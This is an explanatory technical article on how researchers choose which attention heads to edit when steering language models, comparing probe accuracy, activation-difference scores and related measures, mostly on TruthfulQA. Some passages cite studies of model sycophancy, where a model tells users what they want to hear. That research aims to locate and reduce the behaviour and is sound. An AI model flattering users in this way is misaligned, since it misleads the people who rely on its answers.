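# Criteria for choosing which attention heads to intervene on in language models

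## Attention heads, head-level edits and the selection problem

Large language models are stacks of layers, and each layer contains a few dozen attention heads, small units that carry information from one part of the text to another. Shifting or overwriting the output of a few heads while the model runs can make it answer more truthfully, refuse more often, or reply in verse. This is one form of steering, which means changing a model's behavior at run time by editing its internal activations (the numbers it computes between input and output). Steering at the level of heads requires choosing which heads to edit. A selection criterion is a rule for making that choice by scoring every head and selecting those with the highest scores.

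Researchers use half a dozen criteria for choosing which attention heads to intervene on, and they disagree about which to trust and whether the choice matters much. Testing any of these criteria requires access to a model's internals, so the evidence comes from open models. Most of these have about 4 to 14 billion parameters, which is small compared with the largest commercial systems.

### What a head adds to the model

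A transformer, the architecture behind these models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one. Every layer adds its results to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream.

Heads move information between tokens. At each token, a head assigns a weight to every token so far, extracts a short vector from each, and takes the weighted sum, which is the head output z. If the text so far is "The keys to the cabinet", a head might copy the information that "keys" is plural, which a later layer needs to predict "are" rather than "is". The output z often has only 64 or 128 entries, while the residual stream of a 7-billion-parameter model typically has 4,096, so the output projection matrix W_O must map z to the stream's size before it is added to the stream.

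Textbooks usually describe this step as stacking all the head outputs of a layer and multiplying the stack by W_O. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can just as well cut W_O into slices, one per head, and add up the results:

x′ = x + W₁z₁ + W₂z₂ + … + W_H z_H + m

Here x is the residual stream entering the layer, x′ is the stream leaving it, z₁ to z_H are the outputs of the layer's H heads, W₁ to W_H are those heads' slices of W_O, and m is the contribution of the layer's feed-forward network.

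The outputs of a layer's heads are combined only in this sum, so one can alter a single z without changing the others in that layer. Each slice is also linear, so adding a vector v to the output of head 5 adds exactly W₅v to what the layer's attention writes into the stream. *LocUS* (2026), which presents a steering method, gives this additive structure as the reason vector addition is a natural way to intervene. However, later layers receive only the total, and nothing in the stream marks W₅v as coming from head 5. An edit can therefore work at a head that normally has nothing to do with the behavior.

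### Scoring heads, then editing them

Alpaca-7B, an open model used in several of these experiments, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) edited 16 of them. There are roughly 6 × 10³⁴ ways to pick 16 heads out of 1,024, so nobody can try them all.

Most methods get around this with a procedure that Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LOFIT*, set out in general form:

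1. Compute a score S(layer, head) for every head in the model and keep the K heads with the highest scores.
2. At each of those heads, replace z with z + αv, where v is a vector specific to that head and α is the steering strength.

K, the number of heads selected, is usually between 16 and 100. Yin and colleagues used 16, 32 or 48 heads depending on the model, about 3% of the total. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports using 100, while Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) edited only 8 in *COMPASS*. Most scoring rules consider one head at a time, so a top-K list can include several heads that duplicate one another and miss heads that matter only in combination.

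The commonest choice for v is the mean-difference vector. One runs the model on examples that have the target property (say, true answers) and on examples that lack it (false answers), records z at the head in question, and subtracts one average from the other:

d = mean of z with the property − mean of z without it

Heads differ in how widely their outputs vary, so a shift that is tiny for one may be enormous for another. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, the work that made head-level steering popular, dealt with this by rescaling. Their method keeps only the direction of the shift, θ = d/‖d‖, and measures σ, the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ. The edit is then

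z ← z + ασθ

which moves the head α standard deviations toward the property. They apply it at every token the model generates, after the attention step and before W_O. Since the added term never changes, all the edits in one layer collapse into a single constant vector, which one can store in the model as a bias at almost no running cost.

The strengths in use are surprisingly large. Li and colleagues used α = 15 with K = 48, which means pushing each of 48 heads by fifteen standard deviations, far outside the normal range of its outputs. As strength increases, their main score rises and then falls. Values of α from different papers are also hard to compare. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) multiplied the raw mean difference by factors of 1 to 10, without dividing by its length or scaling by σ, so a strength of 10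 means something different in their experiments than in Li and colleagues'. They also tried replacing z with its scaled average on contrasting prompts, which discards what the head computed for the current input.

All of these are fixed edits, meaning that their direction comes from activation averages and only α and K need tuning. A trained edit instead gets its values from gradient descent. Yin and colleagues, for example, freeze the model, attach an adjustable offset vector to each chosen head, and optimize the offsets on at most 500 examples until the model prefers the right answers. Wang and Veitch also let the strength of the edit vary with the layer's current head outputs. Training can find useful vectors that no average of activations would produce, but it requires target answers, a loss function and backward passes, whereas a fixed edit needs only forward passes.

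### TruthfulQA and its scores

Much of the evidence on head selection comes from one benchmark, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. For example, one question asks what happens if you smash a mirror, and a false answer is that you get seven years of bad luck. A model that has learned to imitate human text may well repeat such errors.

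In the main version of the test, the model writes an answer and a judge rates it for truthfulness and informativeness. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, and informative if it helps to settle the question. The second rating is needed because a model that replies "No comment" to everything would be perfectly truthful. Li and colleagues multiply the two scores into one, True*Info. The judge is usually another language model, fine-tuned on human ratings. The original judge agreed with human verdicts on truthfulness 90 to 96% of the time for models whose answers were not in its training data.

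The multiple-choice version uses the probability the model assigns to each of several reference answers, and the model generates no text. MC1 is the share of questions on which the single correct option gets the highest probability, and MC2 is the share of probability assigned to all the true answers combined.

An edit can improve one of the two kinds of score much more than the other. When Li and colleagues steered LLaMA-7B using 5% of the questions to build the edit, True*Info rose from 30.5% to 43.5%, but multiple-choice accuracy rose only from 25.7% to 25.9%. Whether a set of heads "works" for truthfulness therefore depends on the score used.

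The multiple-choice data also have a known flaw. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators replied in *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* with a two-option version, which they now recommend. They found that models scored similarly on both versions and concluded that past results are probably valid. They worried mainly about models that see all the options together and pick the odd one out, but the head-steering papers mostly score each answer separately. Trained edits may be more exposed to the flaw, since they learn from the benchmark's own answers and could pick up how true answers are worded along with what makes them true.

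That caveat applies to the most striking comparison of fixed and trained edits. On Llama 2-7B, Yin and colleagues measured an MC1 of 28.4% without steering, 33.4% with Li and colleagues' fixed edit, and 57.1% with trained offsets on heads chosen by the same rule. Some of the gap between the two edits may come from wording, but it is still very large given that the selection rule did not change.

### Why edit only some of the heads

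The usual argument for selecting heads is that editing fewer of them does less collateral damage. Li and colleagues wanted to be "minimally invasive", and their results support selection, but not quite for that reason. Editing every head of LLaMA-7B gave a True*Info of 35.4% at the best strength they found, against 42.3% for the selected heads. But the all-heads edit shifted the model's predictions on ordinary web text less (a divergence of 0.08, against 0.27), because its best strength was much lower. Selecting heads allowed a stronger edit before answers stopped being informative. These results are for fixed edits. When Wang and Veitch trained an edit across all the heads of Alpaca-7B, it did far better than the fixed edit on selected heads.

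A second attraction of head-level edits is that they can need few resources. A trained edit that learns offsets for 32 heads of 128 entries each has 4,096 parameters, a tiny fraction of the model. The advantage is less clear for a fixed edit, because K and α still have to be chosen by search. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tried twelve values of K and ten of α for every combination of selection rule, edit, task and model, which came to 16,200 experimental settings.

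Researchers also edit individual heads in the hope of learning how the model works. Heads are the parts of the model that carry information between tokens, and interpretability researchers have linked some of them to specific jobs, such as retrieving a fact from earlier in the text. But if editing 16 heads makes a model truthful, that does not by itself show that truthfulness is located in those heads.

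Finding where a model computes a behavior and finding where an edit will change it require separate evidence. A head can carry a lot of information about a property without the rest of the model using it. Dutta and colleagues could predict from most heads whether a model was about to get a math problem right, but steering helped in only a small subset of them. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), describes a head whose attention shifts more than any other's when the model becomes sycophantic, but removing that head barely changes the output. The shift is a consequence of computation elsewhere in the model.

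Editing a head can also steer a model effectively when the head carries little readable information about truthfulness. Wang and Veitch trained edits at 24 single heads drawn at random, and five of them steered the model about as well as fine-tuning did. None of those five heads carried much readable information about truthfulness. Later layers receive only the sum of what heads and other components add to the residual stream, so an edit at a head can affect them whatever that head normally does. Such an edit may be enough for someone who only wants a more truthful model, but its success doesn't show how the model represents truth.

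The standard check on a selection criterion is a random-head baseline, which applies the same edit to the same number of randomly chosen heads. If the random heads do as well, the criterion has added nothing. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) reports that heads ranked by activation difference had no consistent advantage over random heads on 512 test problems.

The choice of random baseline affects the conclusion. A single random set of heads may do well by chance, so Wang and Veitch used 16 sets. Dutta and colleagues drew random heads from the same layers as the selected heads, which is a stricter test than drawing from the whole model. But they used the same steering strength for both groups, which may have put the random heads at a disadvantage because that strength was the one used for the selected heads. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* avoids this by tuning the strength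 separately for each group. Even with separate tuning, fixed edits have a confound that Wang and Veitch note. The score and the vector v come from the same activations, so a head that scores badly also tends to get a noisy vector, which may be why the edit fails.

### The criteria side by side

The main criteria differ considerably in how much computation they need, and knockout, the simplest to describe, is among those that need the most. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* selects 100 heads using 300 examples per dataset. Testing every head by knockout on that many examples would take about 307,000 forward passes per dataset on a model with 1,024 heads. Researchers also combine criteria to reduce computation. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) describes shortlisting the heads from which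 a simple classifier best detects the behavior, then running knockout only on those.

| Criterion | What it measures | Data it needs | Cost with 1,024 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | How well a linear probe (a simple classifier) can read the property from z | Labeled examples with and without the property | One forward pass per example, then 1,024 small classifiers |
| Activation difference | How far z moves, on average, between contrasting inputs | Two contrasting sets of inputs | One forward pass per input, then averages |
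| Learned scaling factors | How strongly training rescales z to improve at the task | A few hundred questions with target answers | One training run through the frozen model |
| Activation patching | Change in the output when z takes its value from a contrasting input | Pairs of contrasting inputs, with a response to each | At least 1,024 forward passes per pair |
| Attribution patching | A gradient-based estimate of the activation-patching effect | The same pairs | Two forward passes and one backward pass per pair |
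| Knockout | Change in the output when z is zero | Inputs and an output to track; no contrasting input | 1,024 forward passes per input |
| Effect of the planned edit | How far the edit itself, at that head, moves the output toward a target | The data behind the edit, plus a target output | From one pass over the data (predicted effect) to a separate test of every head (measured effect) |
| Random choice | Nothing; it serves as the baseline | None | No scoring, but one evaluation per draw |

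## Ranking heads by probe accuracy

Ranking by probe accuracy means training a linear probe on each head's output and intervening on the heads whose probes are most accurate. If the goal is to make a model more truthful, the probes are trained to distinguish true from false answers, because heads whose outputs already differ between the two are a natural place to start. Li and colleagues introduced the criterion in 2023 with Inference-Time Intervention, and researchers still use it as a default and as the baseline for newer rules.

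### How Inference-Time Intervention ranks heads

The method grew out of a mismatch. On TruthfulQA, Li and colleagues could tell true answers from false ones by reading LLaMA-7B's activations, with an accuracy about 40 percentage points above that of the answers the model generated. They inferred that the right answer is often available inside the model even when its text is wrong, and they looked for the heads where that information was easiest to find:

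1. They paired each TruthfulQA question with each of its reference answers, true and false. This gave 5,918 question-answer pairs, each with a label.
2. They ran the model on every pair and recorded the output z of every head at the last token, where the model has processed the whole answer.
3. For each head they fitted a logistic probe, p(true) = sigmoid(θ · z), on four fifths of the pairs. The weights θ define a direction, and the probe classifies an answer by how far z lies along it.
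4. They scored each head by its probe's accuracy on the remaining fifth. Random guessing gives 50%.
5. They kept the K heads with the highest scores and shifted each one along its mean-difference vector.

The scores varied widely. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best, the 18th head in layer 14, reached 83.3%.

In the final method, the probe only picks the heads. Li and colleagues also tried shifting the heads along θ, but at its best strength this gave a True*Info of 34.8%, against 42.3% for the mean-difference vector and 30.5% without steering. The best direction for classifying a head's outputs is therefore not necessarily the best one for steering it. One likely reason is that a classifier favors directions in which outputs vary little within each group, because those separate the groups most cleanly, even if the group averages lie close together there. The mean-difference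 vector points from the average false output to the average true one.

### The case for readable heads

The best argument for the criterion is that it helps exclude heads where the edit would only add noise. If a head's outputs have the same average on true and false answers, any difference measured on a finite sample is noise. The rescaling in Inference-Time Intervention makes this worse because it pushes a head with a meaningless difference as hard as a head with a large one, so some rule has to exclude such heads. *IDEEA* (2026), which presents a newer steering method, argues that steering heads whose probes are near chance adds a noisy direction, which degrades the model without changing the behavior.

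The harm may be smaller than that suggests, at least for a few dozen heads. When Li and colleagues replaced the mean-difference vectors with random directions, True*Info stayed at 31.2%, close to the unsteered score, and the model's predictions on ordinary web text barely changed (a divergence of 0.02, against 0.27 with the mean-difference vectors). Noisy directions at that many heads seem mostly to have little effect, but across a thousand heads the effects could add up and do more harm.

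Ranking heads by probe accuracy also takes little compute, since it needs no gradients, target outputs or steering runs. Li and colleagues report that as few as 40 samples are enough to find useful heads and directions.

The method built on this ranking can work well. It raised True*Info from 32.5% to 65.1% on Alpaca and from 51.5% to 74.0% on Vicuna, both instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA. When Li and colleagues reused the TruthfulQA settings unchanged on LLaMA-7B, accuracy also rose on other tests, from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects.

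*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that probe-derived edits reduced sycophancy more when applied to attention heads than when applied to the residual stream or the feed-forward layers. The edits to heads also worked better than edits along random directions. These results support steering at attention heads and using probes to find the directions, but the paper doesn't test whether the heads with the best probes are better targets than other heads.

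### What the 2023 selection test compared

Li and colleagues tested the selection step on LLaMA-7B by comparing edits to the selected heads, to all heads, and to individual coordinates. To choose the coordinates, they joined the outputs of all heads into one vector, trained a single probe on it, and took the coordinates with the largest weights, as many as K whole heads contain.

| What the edit changes | True*Info | Truthful answers | Divergence on web text |
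|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.5% | 31.6% | 0 |
| All heads | 35.4% | 37.1% | 0.08 |
| Single coordinates | 39.2% | 55.3% | 1.95 |
| Top K heads | 42.3% | 45.1% | 0.27 |

Editing whole heads offered a better compromise than editing coordinates. Editing coordinates produced the most truthful answers, but only about 71% of the answers it produced were informative, compared with 94% for whole heads (both figures are True*Info divided by the truthfulness score). It also disturbed the model's ordinary predictions seven times as much.

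A single probe on all 1,024 heads together reached 84.4% accuracy, barely above the 83.3% of the best individual head. The 128 entries of that one head therefore contain nearly everything a linear probe could find in all the heads combined. This result is equally consistent with truthfulness being concentrated in a few places and with many heads carrying copies of the same information. If many heads carry copies, the top-ranked heads are less special than they look.

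The test also doesn't compare the heads selected by probe accuracy with random heads or heads selected by another rule, so it doesn't show whether selecting by probe accuracy works better than selecting at random.

Later results for Inference-Time Intervention as a whole are mixed. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REAL*, tested it on seven Llama and Qwen models. MC1 rose from 26.9% to 32.9% on Llama 2-7B, but fell from 38.6% to 36.7% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 40.2% to 24.5% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They suspect the drops come from grouped-query attention, common in newer models, in which several heads share the same keys and values. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, found that the method lowered accuracy in three 7-billion-parameter models by 2 to 3 points on MMLU and by 6 to 7 points on CommonsenseQA, compared with ordinary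 few-shot prompting. Both papers used it as a baseline for a method of their own, so they had less reason to tune it carefully. Neither result isolates the choice of heads, since a poor vector or strength could also lower accuracy.

### When hundreds of probes are perfect

A ranking is useful only if the scores differ, and Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a case where most of the scores were about the same in *RealControlBench*, a benchmark for steering methods. The aim was to make a model follow a formatting rule, such as writing only in lowercase, without putting the rule in the prompt. To build the edit, they compared the same questions with and without the instruction appended. They then trained a probe on each of the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B, using the head outputs just before the model starts its answer.

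On all five formatting rules, the median head classified all 40 validation examples correctly. For a rule requiring every response to end with "Hope this helps!", 650 heads had perfect accuracy, and Cai and colleagues needed to select 48. Because the 650 heads were tied on probe accuracy, the selection depended on the tie-breaking method. In the benchmark's safety task, for example, ties were broken by the order of layers and heads, which has nothing to do with the behavior.

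The resulting edit produced the required ending in 0.0% of responses. Every other method that edits activations also scored 0% on that rule in all three models that Cai and colleagues tested, so this result is not strong evidence against the criterion. The lowercase rule is more informative because another edit worked on it. The head-level edit again scored 0%, even though 745 heads had perfect probes, but adding a mean-difference vector to the residual stream at a single layer succeeded 85% of the time. The contrasting prompts therefore did contain a usable direction, but shifting 48 heads with perfect probes did not produce the required behavior. Since the two edits also differ in where they act and how strong they are, the comparison doesn't show whether a different 48 heads would have done better.

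Cai and colleagues suggest that the probes succeeded by detecting the extra words in one set of prompts, which contained an instruction that the other set lacked. Any head that gathers information from the prompt might carry a trace of those words, whether or not it helps the model comply. More validation examples, or a finer score such as the probe's margin of confidence, would break the ties. But the new ranking might not be better, because it could favor the heads with the clearest trace of the extra words.

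Shortcuts can be harder to spot than this. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) applied the Inference-Time Intervention recipe to NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviors as taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. They built the edit from multiple-choice prompts in which, say, option C always meant "expected". They then reassigned the letters without changing the edit. If the edit controlled the judgment, it would now favor whichever letter meant "expected". In all three models they report, it followed the original letter more than the meaning.

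In the original prompts the letter and the judgment always go together, so accuracy on those prompts can't show which of the two a probe detects. Gao and colleagues started with four models but excluded one because the edit produced no gain even with the original letters, a criterion they had set in advance. Shuffling the letters while collecting the activations would prevent probes from using the letter as a shortcut for the judgment, but it would not remove shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

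### When no probe is good

Scores can also be too low to separate the heads. Miao and colleagues tried to predict what they call residual correctness from the heads of DeepSeek-7B-Chat. For each option in a multiple-choice question, this is

r = y − p

where y is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, and p is the probability that the model assigns to the option. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, its residual is 0.4. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.3 has a residual of −0.3. The quantity therefore measures how far the model's confidence is from what it should be.

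They trained a separate probe on each of the model's 960 heads, using neural networks with four small hidden layers instead of linear classifiers. They scored each probe by R², the share of the variation in r that it explains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The best head scored 0.085, and the mean was 0.022.

The signal was also spread widely. Miao and colleagues sorted the heads by R² and added up the scores. The top 48 heads accounted for only 15.8% of the total, and reaching 80% took 526 heads. If the signal were spread evenly, any 48 heads would account for 5%, and reaching 80% would take 768. The top heads carry more than an even share, but editing only those would leave out most of the signal the probes detected.

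Adding R² scores across heads counts shared information more than once, so these percentages should be interpreted with care. Five hundred heads that each carry a different fragment of the information could produce the same curve as five hundred that all carry the same faint signal. Selecting only a few heads would lose a great deal in the first case but very little in the second. Li and colleagues' joint probe barely beat the best single head, which suggests that overlap can be large, although they tested a different property in a different model.

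The target may also be unusually hard. Residual correctness is defined as the part of the answer that the model's output gets wrong, so there is less reason to expect a clear internal signal for it than for whether a sentence the model has just read is true. The result is best taken as evidence about confidence and correctness in one 7-billion-parameter model. It does show that the procedure can produce a top-48 list even when there is no small group of heads to find.

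### Whether a better probe solves the problem

A defender of the criterion can reply that linear probes are crude, and that a more powerful one would rank the heads properly. Zhan and colleagues developed REAL on this premise. They argue that a head's output mixes many kinds of information, so that features relevant to the behavior may not be separable by a straight boundary. Their replacement for the linear probe works in three stages, repeated for every head:

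1. An autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it) shrinks z to half its size and cuts the result into eight segments. It replaces each segment with the nearest of 32 learned code vectors, so z becomes a sequence of eight code numbers. Training also pulls examples with the same label together and pushes examples with different labels apart.
2. Two small recurrent networks learn which code sequences are typical, one from true answers and the other from false answers. For a new answer x, the difference r(x) = log p₊(x) − log p₋(x) measures how much more typical its codes are of true answers.
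3. The head's score is the probability that a randomly chosen true answer gets a higher r than a randomly chosen false one, measured on validation data.

This takes about 50 seconds of training per head, or roughly 14 hours for 1,024 heads trained one after another, though the heads can train in parallel. Fitting logistic probes takes far less time.

Zhan and colleagues report that their method, REAL, achieves an average relative improvement of 20% over Inference-Time Intervention on TruthfulQA, and up to 81.5%. The larger figure is misleading on its own because most of it reflects a drop that Inference-Time Intervention caused on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. MC1 for that model was 40.2% without steering, 24.5% with Inference-Time Intervention and 44.4% with REAL, a gain of about four points over the unsteered model.

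The main comparison also changes more than the selection of heads. REAL steers higher-scoring heads more strongly, multiplying the steering strength at each head by that head's score relative to the highest score. Zhan and colleagues also tested REAL with equal strength at every head, using Llama 2-7B-Chat. With 48 heads and the best of seven strengths for each method, MC1 was 35.2% for heads from linear probes, 38.1% for REAL's heads at equal strength, and 42.8% for REAL's heads with scaled strength. Better selection therefore accounts for about 3 points of the improvement over linear probes, and scaling accounts for the rest.

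When both methods edit all 1,024 heads, so that selection no longer matters, they get the same score, 17.8%, which suggests that the equal-strength comparison isolates the effect of selection. REAL also has an advantage when only one head is edited. Editing its top-ranked head gave 30.9%, while editing the linear probe's top-ranked head gave 27.3%, slightly below the unsteered 28.5%.

REAL's heads also transferred better than heads from linear probes. On MQuAKE, whose questions require several facts, reusing REAL's heads from TruthfulQA raised Llama 2-7B-Chat's exact-match accuracy from 21.0% to 36.4%, compared with 30.4% for the linear-probe heads. That comparison appears to include the scaled strengths. The advantage is smaller with trained edits. Using REAL's heads in Yin and colleagues' method raised MC1 by only 1.3 to 1.5 points over the heads that method normally selects.

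A better probe can therefore find better heads, and selection alone gives a real but modest gain of 3 points. Why this works is less clear. The argument about noisy mean differences supports only linear probes, which can read a head whose mean difference is large relative to its spread. A nonlinear probe can be accurate even when the mean difference is useless for the edit. If a head's output were near zero for false answers and, equally often, strongly positive or strongly negative for true ones, a nonlinear probe could classify the answers perfectly, but the two averages would coincide and the mean-difference vector would be pure noise. The heads REAL selects evidently don't usually behave this way, but its score doesn't exclude heads that do.

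A long-standing concern about probing is that a more powerful probe can compute the answer itself from information in the activations. Its accuracy then reflects what can be computed from z, which may be more than the model itself computes. A more powerful probe also doesn't fix a weak signal, since the probes that Miao and colleagues trained on each head were already nonlinear.

### Why the model may not use what a probe can read

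Inference-Time Intervention was motivated by a mismatch that also raises a problem for selecting heads by probe accuracy. If a probe can identify true answers far more reliably than the model produces them, the model isn't using at least some of the information the probe reads. Intervening on the heads that hold this information assumes that later layers will respond once the signal is stronger. This assumption seems to have held for Alpaca and Vicuna, but probe accuracy alone doesn't guarantee it.

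A little algebra shows why. Let m be some measure of the output, such as how much more probable the true answer is than the false one. A small edit v at head h adds W_h v to the residual stream, where W_h is that head's slice of the output projection, and changes m by approximately

Δm ≈ g · (W_h v)

where g is the gradient of m with respect to the residual stream after the edit. Probe accuracy depends only on how the head's outputs z are arranged for true and false answers. It involves neither W_h nor g. Two heads with identical outputs would get identical scores, even if later layers responded strongly to what one of them writes and hardly at all to the other. Real edits are often too large for this approximation to be accurate, but the missing terms are missing for large edits too.

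Li and colleagues train their probes on the last token of a finished answer, but they steer at every token while the model is writing one. A head might encode that a completed sentence is false without influencing which sentence the model begins, in which case it would rank highly but be a poor place to intervene.

In Miao and colleagues' method, a probe reads the residual stream at one layer and predicts the residual correctness of each answer option. The method adds this prediction to the model's answer probabilities without editing its activations. On RACE, a reading comprehension test, this raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B-Instruct from 61.4% to 74.9%, which suggests that the activations contained information about correctness that the model's output didn't reflect. Some of the improvement may come from what the probe learned from thousands of labeled questions, but the method also worked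 on four benchmarks that were not in the probe's training data. Inference-Time Intervention left accuracy on RACE almost unchanged.

Results on reasoning are similar. Dutta and colleagues could read upcoming correctness from most heads but steer with only a few. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* reports no consistent benefit from steering along probe directions on 256 held-out problems. Editing all 22 available heads improved 3 outcomes and worsened 7, which is too few changes to establish harm but gives no sign of benefit. Conversely, Wang and Veitch's trained edits succeeded at randomly chosen heads with little readable information.

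For a fixed edit, a linear probe can weed out heads whose mean-difference vectors are mostly noise, and it takes little compute. It is much less useful when hundreds of heads pass that test, because their order is a poor guide to which ones will change the output. Cai and colleagues propose using harder probe examples without giveaway cues, and selecting heads by how well interventions work on held-out data. The second proposal addresses the problem directly, but it requires the many steering runs that ranking by probe accuracy was meant to avoid.

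## Ranking heads by the activation difference between contrasting inputs

Ranking heads by the size of the mean-difference vector d selects those whose average outputs on two contrasting sets of inputs differ most. This score takes the least computation, because a fixed edit already requires d at every head it changes. It requires no training, not even of the small classifiers used to measure probe accuracy.

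### How the ranking works

The inputs usually come in pairs, such as one question followed by a true answer and the same question followed by a false one. With n pairs, the mean-difference vector is

d = (1/n) Σ (zᵢ⁺ − zᵢ⁻)

where zᵢ⁺ comes from the member of pair i that has the property and zᵢ⁻ from the member that lacks it. One keeps the K heads with the largest d and steers each along its own d.

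Ranking heads by the activation difference d takes 600 forward passes for 300 pairs, however many heads the model has. The same passes also provide the steering vectors. *IDEEA* computes d at every head and then trains probes to choose among the heads. Ranking by d would avoid training the probes.

The best argument for ranking heads by the size of d is that a large d shows that a head's output depends on the property and in which direction the output changes. If d is small, the average may be mostly noise. A small d also produces a small edit when the method adds d without rescaling it.

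However, d contains everything that differs on average between the two sets. Pairing the inputs removes some of these differences. For example, the topic of a question affects both inputs in a pair, so it cancels in the subtraction. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) goes further by pairing each right answer with the wrong answer closest to it in meaning. But pairing can't remove a difference that is present in every pair. The added instruction in Cai and colleagues' formatting prompts, for example, would give a large d at any head whose activation reflects those words.

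Activation differences can also be used to screen heads before a test that takes more compute. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes scoring all 384 heads of Pythia-410M, a small open model, by how much their output along one fixed direction changes between contrasting inputs. Only the 192 heads with the largest changes go on to the next stage, which intervenes on one head at a time. This halves the number of interventions but risks discarding an important head whose output changes little.

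### Three ways to measure the difference

The size of d can be defined in at least three ways. Let θ = d/‖d‖, let W_h be as before, and let σ be the standard deviation of z along θ within each set.

- The raw norm, ‖d‖, is the distance between the head's two average outputs.
- The normalized norm, ‖d‖/σ, is that distance relative to how much the outputs vary anyway.
- The projected norm, ‖W_h d‖, is the distance between the head's two average contributions to the residual stream.

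The raw norm is the simplest of the three, but it depends on an arbitrary choice of units. To see why, write out how a head produces its output. Leaving out bias terms,

z = W_V (a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_T x_T)

where x₁ to x_T are the layer's inputs at the tokens so far, a₁ to a_T are the head's attention weights, and W_V is its matrix of value weights. The head then adds W_h z to the residual stream. Now multiply W_V by a positive number c and divide W_h by c. The attention weights stay the same because they don't depend on W_V, so

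z′ = cz

W_h′ z′ = (W_h/c)(cz) = W_h z

The head makes the same contribution as before, so the model gives the same output for every input. But the mean difference is now d′ = cd, so the raw norm is c times larger. The spread σ also grows by a factor of c, which leaves ‖d‖/σ unchanged. The projected norm is unchanged too, since W_h′d′ = W_h d.

Rescaling can therefore give the heads any raw-norm ranking without changing what the model does. Head h has a raw norm of r when its c is r/‖d‖, provided d isn't zero. In models with grouped-query attention, the heads in a group share their value weights and so must share one c. Rescaling can then reorder heads from different groups, but not heads within a group.

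Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, uses this rescaling to test gradient-based scores and proves that they have a similar defect. In one experiment, Kim made a copy of a text classifier, rescaled the copy's query and key weights without changing its predictions, and used gradient scores to choose 22 heads to remove from each version. Four of the 22 heads differed between the two versions. After the removals, one version was 50.92% accurate and the other 94.84%.

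That experiment used deliberate rescaling, and the imbalance in ordinary models seems to be much milder. In eight public text-encoder and vision models, Kim found that factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to balance the paired weight matrices, probably because weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favors pairs of similar size. If chat models are similar, the choice of units would mostly reorder heads whose raw norms are already close. But some compression methods move scale from one weight matrix to another, so a compressed copy of a model could produce a different ranking. The projected norm avoids this problem and requires one small matrix multiplication per head.

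Multiplying by c is a special case. As *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) sets out, the value weights can absorb any invertible matrix G if the output weights absorb its inverse, so that z becomes Gz and W_h becomes W_h G⁻¹. The projected norm is still unchanged. The normalized norm can change if G stretches some directions of z more than others. A score that avoids this uses the full covariance matrix Σ of the head's outputs within each set:

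δ = √(dᵀ Σ⁻¹ d)

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) ranks heads by a statistic that follows δ.

| Score | Formula | When z is multiplied by c | When z is multiplied by G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw norm | ‖d‖ | Multiplied by c | Can change |
| Normalized norm | ‖d‖/σ | Unchanged | Can change |
| Full-covariance separation | √(dᵀΣ⁻¹d) | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Projected norm | ‖W_h d‖ | Unchanged | Unchanged |

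### What the corrected scores measure

A score that doesn't depend on the units can still pick the wrong heads. Kim makes this point about pruning. Balancing the weights caused the same heads to be pruned from both copies of a model, but removing those heads could still harm accuracy.

The normalized norm and δ turn out to be close relatives of probe accuracy. Suppose a head's outputs follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with the same covariance in both sets. Take one random example from each set. The best linear probe then puts them in the right order with probability

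Φ(δ/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is 76% for δ = 1 and 98% for δ = 3. Ranking by δ thus amounts to ranking by how well a linear probe could do. It has one practical advantage over accuracy, which is that δ keeps growing after accuracy reaches 100%, so it would break ties like the one among Cai and colleagues' 650 perfect heads. But neither δ nor the normalized norm takes any account of how later layers use the head's output. *Auditing the Judge* uses its selected heads only for reading information about correctness, where this doesn't matter.

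These scores also come out too high on small samples. Suppose a head ignores the property, and its 128 output entries vary independently with standard deviation s. With n examples in each set, sampling noise alone gives d an expected squared length of 128 × 2s²/n. For n = 40, the two averages would appear to be about 2.5 standard deviations apart, and by the formula above the head would look 96% readable. With 1,000 examples per set, the apparent distance falls to about 0.5. Correlation between the entries of real heads usually reduces the problem, as does good pairing. It is safer to compute θ on half the data and measure the separation along θ on the other half.

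The projected norm is closer than probe accuracy to measuring a head's effect under steering, because it includes W_h. But it leaves out the gradient g, which determines how the output responds to what the head writes. For an edit of αd, the approximate effect g · (αW_h d) can't exceed α‖g‖‖W_h d‖, but it can be far smaller. Two random directions in a residual stream of 4,096 entries have a typical cosine of about 1/64, so a head could write a large difference into the stream and barely affect the target behavior.

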